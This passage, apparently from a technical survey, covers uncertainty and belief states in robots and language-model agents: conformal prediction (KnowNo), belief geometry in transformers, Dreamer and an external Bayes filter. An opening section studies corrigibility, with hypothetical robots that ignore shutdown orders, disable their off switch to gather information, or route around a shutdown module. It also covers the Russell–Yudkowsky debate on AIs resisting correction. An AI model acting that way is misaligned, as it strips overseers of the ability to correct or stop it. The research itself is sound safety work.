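They also find that a robot acting on a point estimate, the single set of preferences that best fits the orders, chooses the same actions even if its designer misjudged how erratic the human is. A different assumption about this scales all the estimated preferences up or down together, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A robot that averages over its whole belief lacks this protection, because the assumption also affects how heavily the robot weighs the orders relative to its starting belief.

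The point-estimate robot can also test its own model. An estimate based on a single order should nearly always lead the robot to the action ordered, because some set of preferences usually explains the order. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to the same action. If the actions often differ, its model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

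In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that such tests can't catch every error. For example, a robot's software might treat two different actions as one. The robot would predict the human's choice perfectly during the trial and then carry out the worse of the two.

In Carey's main example, a robot can earn 1 point safely or take a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50. The human knows which value is correct and can advise the robot. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's programming makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. It then prefers the risky action whatever she advises, and ignores an instruction to shut down. The error does harm in half of these cases, or 5% of all games, which loses 2.5 points per game on average. That is more than the 2 points the human could win at best.

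This is the zero-probability trap again. In the running example, a robot would fall into it if it believed *U* was either +10 or +2 and had ruled out negative values. When the human reached for the switch, the robot could only conclude that she was making a mistake.

Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that shuts the robot down on command, whatever the robot believes. With the shutdown response built in, the human in the example can earn 0.9 points on average. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work, it takes that route, so it must also have no incentive to avoid the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to remove that incentive by ranking deference and access to the switch above any expected gain on the task, though a robot can meet these requirements and still not be useful.

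### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further objection, that even an uncertain robot might disable its switch if it has another source of information, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the robot in the running example could find out *U* elsewhere for 0.5 points. Doing so would be worth 5.5 points, while deferring to a human with a 10% error rate would be worth only 5.

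*updated deference*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives a general argument that a robot that expects to learn its user's preferences by observation has a better option than shutting down. It can keep running, finish learning and then act. If its learning method would lead it to the wrong goal, the robot will resist correction from the start, because it can foresee that shutdown would prevent it from pursuing that goal.

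Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only of the colour. It will ask about the colour, but will not let anyone stop it from making paperclips. The blog also published an exchange between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

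Russell replied that an AI would be in this position only if someone had given every goal except paperclips a probability of zero. An AI with a broad enough starting belief would move towards people's real preferences, and meanwhile ask before doing anything that might be harmful. Even if it ended up with slightly wrong preferences, people could still get 99.9% of the possible benefit.

Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from human values. The AI would stop learning when further evidence was no longer worth gathering, which could be long before it was certain. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the AI off, but it still would not let its designers correct a mistake in the rule.

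Both accept that a robot loses its reason to defer if its design rules out what the user actually wants, but they disagree about whether a designer can avoid this. Carey's case for a separate shutdown module does not depend on who is right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats deference as depending on three conditions: the robot's uncertainty is calibrated, the human's decisions are informative, and the robot cannot get the same information elsewhere.

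These are mathematical results about idealised robots. They show when deferring is worthwhile, but not how to give a trained neural network the right uncertainty about human preferences.

### KnowNo: asking when several readings remain

Uncertainty about a single instruction is easier to handle. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, uses a language model to write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds option E for anything not listed. The language model then chooses among the letters, and KnowNo reads the probability it gives to each one. KnowNo compares letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

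Language models are often overconfident, so KnowNo does not take these probabilities at face value. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from tasks whose right answers are known:

1. Collect *N* calibration tasks and label the right option in each.
2. Score each task as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model did badly.
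3. Choose the acceptable failure rate *ε* and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Take the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, and call it *q*.
4. For a new task, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. These options form the prediction set.
5. If the set holds exactly one option, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the user.

Suppose there are nine calibration tasks and the acceptable failure rate is 20%. The model gave the right options probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each score is one minus the probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The cutoff is the score at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, counting from the lowest. That score is 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30.

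| Instruction | Probabilities of the five options | Options kept | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.88, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 1 | Acts |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.48, 0.37, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 | 2 | Asks which bowl |
| "Tidy up" | 0.27, 0.24, 0.20, 0.17, 0.12 | 0 | Asks for help |

The method works because, if the new task comes from the same source as the nine calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the first eight, in which case the set contains the right option. That 80% chance holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model produces a lower threshold and larger sets, so the robot asks more questions.

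### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over new tasks and possible calibration sets, and a particular set may be unrepresentative. With only nine calibration tasks, there is a 7% chance that the true rate is below 60%. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and a stricter threshold, so that they could be 99% confident of reaching the target with the calibration set they had. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%. Labelling the 400 tasks took 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for tasks with several steps.

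The guarantee applies to all tasks taken together, not to each kind of task or to the tasks on which the robot acts without asking. If the robot asks on half of its tasks and always includes the right option in its question, it can reach 85% overall while being wrong on 30% of the tasks where it doesn't ask.

A robot with an 85% chance of choosing correctly at each of five independent steps gets all five right only 44% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by its worst step, so that the target success rate applies to the whole sequence.

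The guarantee fails if new tasks differ from the calibration tasks or if the user answers wrongly. It also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability exceeds a target. This approach would work if the model's probabilities were accurate. They adjusted Simple Set's target so that both methods produced correct plans at the same rate, then compared how often each asked for help. They ran two experiments, one with a robot arm that sorted toy food over several steps and one with a mobile robot that did single-step jobs in an office kitchen.

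| Task and method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In both experiments, the share of steps on which KnowNo asked for help was 14 percentage points lower than with Simple Set. It still needed help at some point in 92% of the food-sorting trials, though the researchers had deliberately made the tasks ambiguous. In the kitchen, the rate of completed tasks was 11 percentage points lower than the rate of correct plans because the robot sometimes failed to carry out the plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

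Another model tested, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, tended to favour options D and E over A and B. In tests without hardware, it still planned correctly 87% of the time, but the robot had to ask for help on 86% of tasks.

### Later work on conformal prediction

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined the assumption that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses changes of subject matter. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses settings where others react to the robot, so changing the robot's behaviour can make old calibration data unrepresentative. It cites SafePath (2025), a system that applies conformal prediction to navigation with language models.

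*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the fixed scoring rule with a context-dependent rule that a robot learns. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to exchanges in which a language model gathers information over several turns.

The guarantee can fail even if the tasks stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) finds that changing the settings a model runs with can alter its scores enough to invalidate the calibration. In the nine-task example, suppose a new setting raises a rival option's probability and lowers the right option's from 0.45 to 0.28. The old threshold of 0.30 would then exclude the right answer. An operator who changes the settings therefore needs to recalibrate.

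### Facts marked true, false or unknown

KnowNo asks a person when it is unsure, but a robot can often find out for itself. In *Seeing is Believing*, Zhao, McClinton and colleagues describe BKLVA, a 2025 planner that marks each fact as known to be true, known to be false or unknown. For example, a robot told to throw away empty cups may not be able to see into them from the front. "Cup 1 is empty" starts as unknown, and the robot can look from above to check.

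A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, assesses each fact using the robot's cameras. The planner has two kinds of action: some change the world, such as picking up a cup, and others only provide information. The result of looking is uncertain, so the planner treats each look as two imaginary actions, one for each possible result, and plans with whichever suits the goal. It might plan to look into cup 1, find it empty and throw it away. If the cup turns out to be full, the robot updates the fact and makes a new plan. Splitting each look into two actions allows the robot to use a fast, conventional planning program, but its plans assume that every look will give the result that suits the goal.

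Zhao and colleagues tested BKLVA in simulations that used real photographs, with ten runs per task. The table does not include a planner that chose at random and never succeeded.

| Method | Moving visible cups | Emptying a closed drawer | Finding and weighing sealed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model chooses the actions | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Image captions, then a language model | 100% | 10% | 0% |
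| Labelled facts, then a language model | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| BKLVA | 100% | 80% | 70% |

BKLVA's advantage on the two tasks with hidden objects is large, even for ten runs. But BKLVA differs from the other methods in both its record of unknown facts and its conventional planner, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed. When everything was visible, BKLVA always took the shortest path, while the other methods wasted steps checking things they could already see. The researchers also demonstrated BKLVA on a real Spot robot, but didn't compare it with other methods there.

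The method assumes that observations are never wrong. If the vision-language model were right about each fact 95% of the time, independently, it would get 20 facts all right only 36% of the time. The planner can include a look only for a fact marked as unknown, and a known fact never becomes unknown again. If the robot misjudges a cup, it therefore won't plan a second look, though a picture taken for another purpose might reveal the error. Zhao and colleagues suggest using probabilities and Bayesian updates to handle such mistakes.

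### What each kind of belief can support

| | Prediction set | True, false or unknown | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the robot asks or looks | Several options remain, or none | The plan needs an unknown fact | The expected benefit exceeds the cost |
| Allows for what is at stake | No | No | Yes |
| Handles contrary evidence | Only by making a new set | By replacing the old value | By shifting the odds |
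| Depends on | Tasks like the calibration tasks | Correct observations | Accurate probabilities |

Suppose a robot gives one reading of an instruction a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and asking a question carries a penalty of 1 point. If a mistake would put an apple in the wrong drawer, with a penalty of 2, the expected penalty for acting is 0.2 and the robot should go ahead. If a mistake would throw away something the user needs, with a penalty of 50, the expected penalty is 5 and the robot should ask. With a threshold of 0.30, a prediction set contains only the more likely reading, so the robot acts in both cases. A planner with three-valued facts would treat the user's meaning as unknown and ask in both cases.

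Probabilities also help with searching. If an object has a 70% chance of being in one drawer, 20% in another and 10% in a third, a robot that opens them from most to least likely needs 1.4 attempts on average. A robot that knows only that each drawer's contents are unknown has no reason to prefer one order, and a random order takes 2 attempts on average. However, three-valued facts let the robot plan long tasks with an ordinary planner, without estimating any probabilities.

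Prediction sets are useful when the model's probabilities are unreliable. Suppose the model always gives one reading a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, but the first is right only 60% of the time. If the penalty for a mistake is 5, a robot that uses these probabilities calculates an expected loss of 0.5 from acting and doesn't ask, although the true expected loss is 2. Conformal prediction would detect the problem, because the right reading would have a probability of only 0.1 in about 40% of the calibration tasks. With a target of 80%, the threshold would fall to 0.1, the set would contain both readings, and the robot would ask.

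## Neural networks that form beliefs without being designed to

For most of the beliefs described so far, a designer had to decide which hidden states were possible, how they changed and how reliable the sensors were. A designer can skip this work by training a neural network with memory end to end. The network receives raw observations, and training adjusts it until it predicts or acts well. It can represent whatever uncertainty helps with that.

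A recurrent network does this by updating a memory *h* after each action and observation. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set this update beside the Bayes filter:

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad b_t = f(b_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A belief state is a sufficient statistic, so a network that stored it could predict as well as one that stored every past observation. But this doesn't guarantee that training will produce anything like a belief state, or that a person could find it among the network's activations.

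### Reading a belief out of a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for beliefs in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on letters from a hidden Markov process, which is like a POMDP without actions. A hidden state changes at random and emits a letter at each step.

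Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states, which we can name A, B and C after the letter each one favours. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. The new state then emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The Bayes filter gives these beliefs:

| Letters seen | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
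|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, then A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, then B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, then A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The order of the letters matters here, unlike the order of the growls in the tiger problem, because the state may change between letters.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Each new letter moves the belief towards a corner, so the whole triangle maps onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. The next letter does the same to that copy. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. This gave Shai and colleagues a detailed shape to look for.

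The transformer had four layers and saw at most ten letters at a time. Its only training was to predict the next letter, so it never received the hidden states or their probabilities. The researchers then ran it on all the possible inputs and recorded its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the matrix *W* and constants *c* that best turned these activations *a* into the correct beliefs *b*:

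$$b \approx Wa + c$$

When they plotted the regression's output, the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each activation was paired with the wrong one, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, which showed that the regression wasn't creating the pattern by itself.

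However, Mess3 can't show that the network stores more than its next prediction, because in this process the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the first bit affects the third. For example, if the second bit is 0, the third will equal the first. A network that kept only its 50:50 prediction for the second bit would lose the information it needs to predict the third.

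This process has 36 distinct beliefs. The distances between them explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31%. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter for later predictions. No single layer held the whole belief, so the researchers had to combine the activations from all the layers to recover it.

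### Beliefs as predictions

A network can keep these distinctions without a list of hidden states because predictions can replace a belief. In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed predictive state representations, which describe a system by the probabilities of future observations. Each probability is for one test, such as whether the agent will hear a growl on the left if it listens now.

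In the tiger problem, if the tiger is on the left with probability *b*, the answer to that test is

$$0.85b + 0.15(1-b) = 0.15 + 0.7b$$

After one growl on the left, *b* is 0.85 and the answer is 0.745. An agent that stored 0.745 could act just as well as one that stored 0.85, without any concept of a tiger. For a POMDP with finitely many states, the representation never needs more tests than states. Anyone can check its probabilities against what the agent later observes, whereas checking a belief about hidden states requires knowing the true state.

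### Larger models and more natural text

Shai and colleagues tested processes with only three to five hidden states. A belief about the facts behind ordinary language would have far too many dimensions to fit into a residual stream unless the network compressed it. A follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), suggests one way to do this. It shows that when a process consists of independent parts, a network can store a separate belief about each part in its own set of dimensions. Ten independent parts with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but the separate beliefs need only 20 numbers. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to transformers trained on two interacting agents, with a separate belief for each agent.

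Large language models can also form such beliefs about a process that first appears in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. The researchers designed 30 of the processes for the study, so these are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

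From that point, linear regression could recover the correct belief with an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. An *R*² of 1 is a perfect fit, and an *R*² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Some of this fit is misleading, because the regression also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended only on the previous letter or on no earlier letters. The regression still did better on the real sequences for most processes.

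Balcells and colleagues also edited the models' activations at the last ten letters to match a different belief, and the models' predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. The shift is stronger evidence than a good fit because it indicates that the models use the information. However, the researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well, and the smallest model often did poorly even on these.

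*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used something closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote normal-looking text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. Each direction stayed active for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, and then one of its two neighbours replaced it. A small transformer trained on this text had to work out the active direction from its subtle effect on the wording.

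| What Jerpelea tested | Correct direction | Fit to the ideal belief (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer, with access to the writing model | 76.2% | 1 |
| Transformer trained on the ring | 57.7% | 0.49 |
| Transformer trained on jumps to any direction | 52% | 0.41 |

Random guessing among the eight directions would be right 12.5% of the time. The transformer in the last row saw the same directions in training and did nearly as well, although it could not learn the ring. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from recognising the current direction in the wording, and only a small part from knowing which direction can follow which. In terms of the Bayes filter, the network had learned the observation model better than the transition model.

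In ordinary text, nobody knows the true hidden states, so there is no correct belief to compare with. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. If such a shape represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of 13 candidates passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

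Only one of those five also gave a promising result when Levinson edited the activations. It seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person. But its score of 0.42 was not far above the 0.36 that one of the random groups reached, and it failed the prediction test for points in the middle of the triangle, where a mixed belief should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The evidence that networks form beliefs is strong for artificial processes but still weak for natural language.

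### Memories trained on reward

An agent trained only to earn reward might store less information than a network trained to predict everything it sees. Lambrechts and colleagues tested this with recurrent networks in several simulated tasks. In one, a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. The agent has to remember the sign for 50 steps.

The researchers measured how many bits of information the network's memory contained about the correct belief. Knowing the exact position and the treasure's direction takes 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. In a version where the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, the best policies had at least 4.5 bits.

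When the researchers added variables that had no effect on the reward, the memory held less information about them as training went on. This keeps a learned belief compact. But if a designer later gives the agent a new goal that depends on one of those variables, the memory may no longer track it.

In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) prove that a memory that only adds and scales numbers can reproduce the belief exactly if the hidden state changes in a fully predictable way. In the tiger problem, for example, the tiger stays where it is, so each growl multiplies or divides the odds by 0.85/0.15. In logarithms, this means adding or subtracting 1.73, so the agent only needs to keep a running total.

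### The Dreamer agents

Between a hand-built filter and an unstructured memory lies the recurrent state-space model, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues use in their Dreamer agents. It has a memory *h*, which the network calculates without randomness, and a latent variable *z*, which it draws at random from a learned distribution:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

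The prior distribution *p* predicts the latent variable before the observation arrives, and the posterior distribution *q* revises that prediction afterwards. Training teaches the model to reconstruct observations and predict rewards, and pulls the prior towards the posterior. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that the memory captures long-term structure while the latent variable represents uncertainty.

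Once the model can generate its own latent variables, the agent can practice without the real environment. *Hieros* (2023) describes how the third version of Dreamer trains its policy entirely on imagined sequences. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that this version handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch.

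The pair (*h*, *z*) resembles a belief because it summarises the past, and because the model predicts and then corrects, as a Bayes filter does. *ELVIS* (2026) calls the pair a filtered belief. But the policy receives *z* as a single draw, without the probabilities of the alternatives. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) points out that the agent can always observe its own latent state, so the model turns the problem into one where nothing is hidden.

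If *z* represented the tiger's position, then after one growl on the left it would be "left" 85% of the time and "right" 15% of the time. A policy that read only *z* would have the same problem as the best-guess pipeline, with some random errors added. But the policy also reads *h*, which may contain something like the count of growls. *z* may not even represent the tiger's position, since it could help reconstruct the observations by recording only the latest growl. The agent may therefore wait for the right amount of evidence even if nobody can identify a number that represents its confidence.

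Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the model's method of inference also makes it overestimate how random the environment is. This overestimate helped the agents learn. When they replaced the method with one based on Kalman updates, the agents performed better on tasks where judging randomness correctly was crucial and equally well on standard tasks.

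When planning ahead, the model has no future observations, so it must generate imagined steps from the prior alone. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) examines this limitation in a driving model. If the posterior captures a sign of danger that the prior hasn't learned to predict, the imagined futures won't include it.

### Plain memory against specialised methods

Researchers had often reported that ordinary recurrent agents did worse than methods designed for hidden information. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, suspected that poor implementations were the cause. They carefully tuned a recurrent agent and compared it with six specialised methods on the tasks that the developers of those methods had used. Their agent did about as well or better in 18 of 21 environments.

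Two of the comparisons bear most directly on beliefs:

- VRM learns a separate model of how the environment works, including its randomness. The test used eight tasks with simulated walking or running robots, in which the agent could observe either positions or velocities but not both. The recurrent agent did better in six of them, trained five times faster and used 200 times less memory.
- variBAD learns an explicit estimate of which task it faces, such as the direction in which a robot should run. Against the original version, the recurrent agent won with a simulated cheetah but lost with a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Ni and colleagues note that the type of learning algorithm they used also tends to do worse on those two robots when nothing is hidden.

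These results show that a separate belief module is often unnecessary, but they don't compare a learned memory with an accurate, hand-built belief, since VRM and variBAD also learn their estimates from data. Many of the tasks also involve little lasting ambiguity. When velocity is hidden, for instance, two successive positions nearly determine it, so the agent may need only one good estimate.

Tuning had large effects too. On one task, changing the learning algorithm raised the recurrent agent's score from 311 to 2,124. Agents that could see the hidden facts often scored lower than the recurrent agent, which Ni and colleagues attribute to settings chosen for the recurrent agent. A lead of a few points in such a comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent handles uncertainty.

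*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces POBAX, a benchmark meant to separate these effects. In its tasks, better scores come from coping with hidden information, not from other improvements. POBAX covers more kinds of hidden information than earlier benchmarks, which left out cases such as blocked views and opponents with unknown intentions.

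### When conditions change

A learned belief depends on its training data, just as a hand-built one depends on its models. Suppose a network learns the tiger problem with a sensor that is 85% accurate, and someone then replaces the sensor with one that is 65% accurate. If the network has learned to open a door at a lead of three growls, it will keep doing so and lose money, as the misspecified Bayes filter did. The filter's designer can correct it by changing one number, but the network has no such number and must be retrained.

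Training on varied conditions can prevent this. If half the training games use each sensor, the pattern of growls also provides evidence about which sensor is in use. After four growls on the left and one on the right, the correct belief in the left is 0.93, compared with 0.9945 for an agent that assumes 85% accuracy. A network can learn this adjustment from the training games. A designer could build it into a Bayes filter by adding the sensor's accuracy to the hidden state, but would have to anticipate that the accuracy varies.

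Ni and colleagues trained their agent to control a hopping robot with one range of physical properties and tested it on a separate range. It did better on the new range than the specialised method, which needed to know those properties during training. But the version that did best across the benchmark succeeded in only 29% of these unfamiliar cases. Training on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64 raised this to 42%, so a longer memory did not help in this test.

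Lambrechts and colleagues instead changed the agents' behaviour, by mixing random actions into their policies. The more random the actions were, the less information the memory held about the correct belief, though it still held some when every action was random. The network's output may not show this gradual decline. The localisation program amcl, by contrast, can detect when the sensor readings stop fitting its belief by comparing its two running averages, and can then respond.

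### Confidence that other parts can't use

Even an accurate learned belief may not reach the part of the system that decides whether to wait. Balcells and colleagues found that the models' final predictions were typically only about as good as those of a program that uses just the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, a simple readout trained on the activations of an intermediate layer predicted better than the model itself. A separate program that read only the models' outputs would therefore have missed some of the information inside the models.

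An engineer could connect such a readout to the program that decides when to ask or wait. But training the readout requires examples with known beliefs, which are available for artificial processes but rarely for real ones. Correcting a belief inside the network is harder. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that language models reading numerical data represent their beliefs on curved surfaces, so an edit that moves the activations in a straight line can take them off the surface.

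Some designers therefore give the network a dedicated place for the belief and let training fill it. In *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), the policy reads two learned quantities, an estimate and its uncertainty, instead of an unlabelled memory. Another program could use the same uncertainty to decide when to wait. Training for reward doesn't ensure that the uncertainty is calibrated, so an engineer would still have to compare it with the size of the actual errors. Like a Kalman filter's belief, an estimate with a single measure of spread can represent only one peak.

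## Language-model agents with a probability calculation outside the model

Most language-model agents don't store a belief separately. The model repeatedly reads a transcript of everything it has done and seen and writes its next action, and the result is then added to the transcript. The model could work out the right belief from the transcript every time, but it responds to the text, and two texts that imply the same belief can look different. In the tiger problem, an agent should act the same way after hearing "left, left" as after hearing "left, right, left, left". A language model might open a door after the short history but keep listening after the long one because the long one includes a contrary growl.

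The probabilities that a language model gives to its next word don't solve this. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that these can be concentrated on one word while the task is still uncertain, or spread over several when it isn't. For example, a model writing a function to average a list of numbers may give 99% to each piece of "return total / count", because programmers nearly always write it that way. Those probabilities don't show whether the list can be empty, which would make the function crash. Conversely, a model that reliably answers that the capital of France is Paris may split its first-word probability between "Paris" and "The".

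Several designs from 2026 therefore leave the language model as it is and calculate the belief in a separate program.

### The Belief-State Engine

In a preprint with experiments from September 2026, Chattopadhayay and Halder describe their Belief-State Engine, a Bayes filter that runs outside the language model. After each observation, the filter updates the belief and writes it into a new prompt. For the tiger problem, the prompt gives the goal, the points, the available actions and a probability for each position of the tiger, to four decimal places. The model replies with an action. The prompt never includes the transcript, so the model can't respond to differences between histories that lead to the same belief.

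The theory starts from four axioms about an agent and its summary of the past:

- The agent can update the summary from its previous value, the latest action and the latest observation, without going back to the transcript.
- The summary predicts the hidden state and the next observation as well as the whole transcript does.
- The summary is a probability distribution over the hidden states.
- The agent chooses its actions from the summary alone.

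The Bayes filter satisfies the first three, and hiding the transcript satisfies the last. The main theorem is that the filter and the language model together then form a valid policy for the version of the problem in which the belief is the state. The designer must supply the environment's transition and observation models, and the guarantee does not apply to the real environment if these are wrong.

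Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show the language model chooses well. A program that always opened the left-hand door would satisfy all four axioms.

### Forty games with the tiger

The preprint's abstract lists six rival methods and ten ablations, which are tests that remove or change one part of the system. But the results section covers only two rivals and three ablations, because the full plan would have needed about 100,000 paid calls to a language model. One rival saw only the latest growl, while the other kept a belief in its own words and rewrote it at each step. Both rivals and the preprint's own method used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and played the same 40 games, each starting with a free growl.

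| Result | Latest growl only | Belief in words | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 32 | 32 | 38 |
| Average return | −12.0 | −12.0 | +3.1 |
| Further listens per game | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Tokens per game | 459 | 249 | 1,270 |

Like the best-guess pipeline, the competing methods opened a door after the first growl in every game. The engine used nearly three times as many tokens as the method that was given only the latest growl, mainly because it listened more often. Each call to the model was only slightly longer.

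The difference in returns is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from −25.8 to 1.8 for the rivals and from −4.4 to 8.2 for the engine. Neither rival's prompt mentioned that a growl comes from the correct side only 85% of the time, while the engine's filter had this figure built in. A model that treats the first growl as reliable has no reason to listen again. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of holding a belief from the benefit of knowing how reliable the sensor is.

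Calibration is similarly hard to compare. The engine's average Brier score was 0.234, while the belief in words scored 0.500, the same as a constant 50:50 forecast. But the scoring software recorded 50:50 whenever it could not find usable probabilities in the model's text, so the 0.500 may partly reflect that rule. The engine's filter used the simulator's own probabilities, so its beliefs were bound to be well calibrated.

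In the ablations, removing the correction step left the belief at 50:50, and the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games. Removing the prediction step did no visible harm, because the tiger stays still while the agent listens. Sampling the model's words more randomly also made no clear difference.

Chattopadhayay and Halder also wanted to measure whether each agent acted the same way after histories with equal beliefs, but the tiger games produced no suitable pairs of histories. They found 24 pairs in a second simulated task, which had 64 hidden states. There the engine acted more consistently than the agent with a belief in words, but the agent that saw only the latest observation was at least as consistent as the engine. The three methods' returns on that task were too close to tell apart.

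### What the language model adds

The prompt in the tiger games told the model to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. Listening loses 1 point, so the model should listen until the expected reward for opening a door is above −1. The door must then be safe with a probability above 0.90, which requires hearing at least two more growls from one door than from the other. A one-line program could follow this rule, and would average about 4.5 points in this version of the game, where each step's points count for 95% as much as the previous step's. A standard planner that looked further ahead would wait for a lead of three growls and average about 5.0.

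The engine's average of 3.1 comes from too few games to show that GPT-4o did worse than such a program. The setup lost only two of the 40 games in the first run, but when Chattopadhayay and Halder reran it on 25 of them, it won only 21. They attribute the change to GPT-4o giving different answers to the same prompt.

A language model could be more useful where the goal is given in ordinary words, or where an operator wants to edit a prompt to change the rule for choosing actions, but these experiments did not test either case. The researchers planned but did not run two standard planning methods, QMDP and POMCP, which would have shown what the same filter can achieve without a language model.

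### A controller that decides when to ask for more evidence

The Belief-State Engine leaves the choice of action to the language model. In a position paper dated May 2026, Papamarkou and colleagues argue that the controller, the program that coordinates the models, should make that choice instead, using evidence from language models and other tools. The controller would follow Bayesian principles, but the models would not need to change. The controller would keep a belief about something that matters to the task, such as whether a piece of code works, and call another tool only when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

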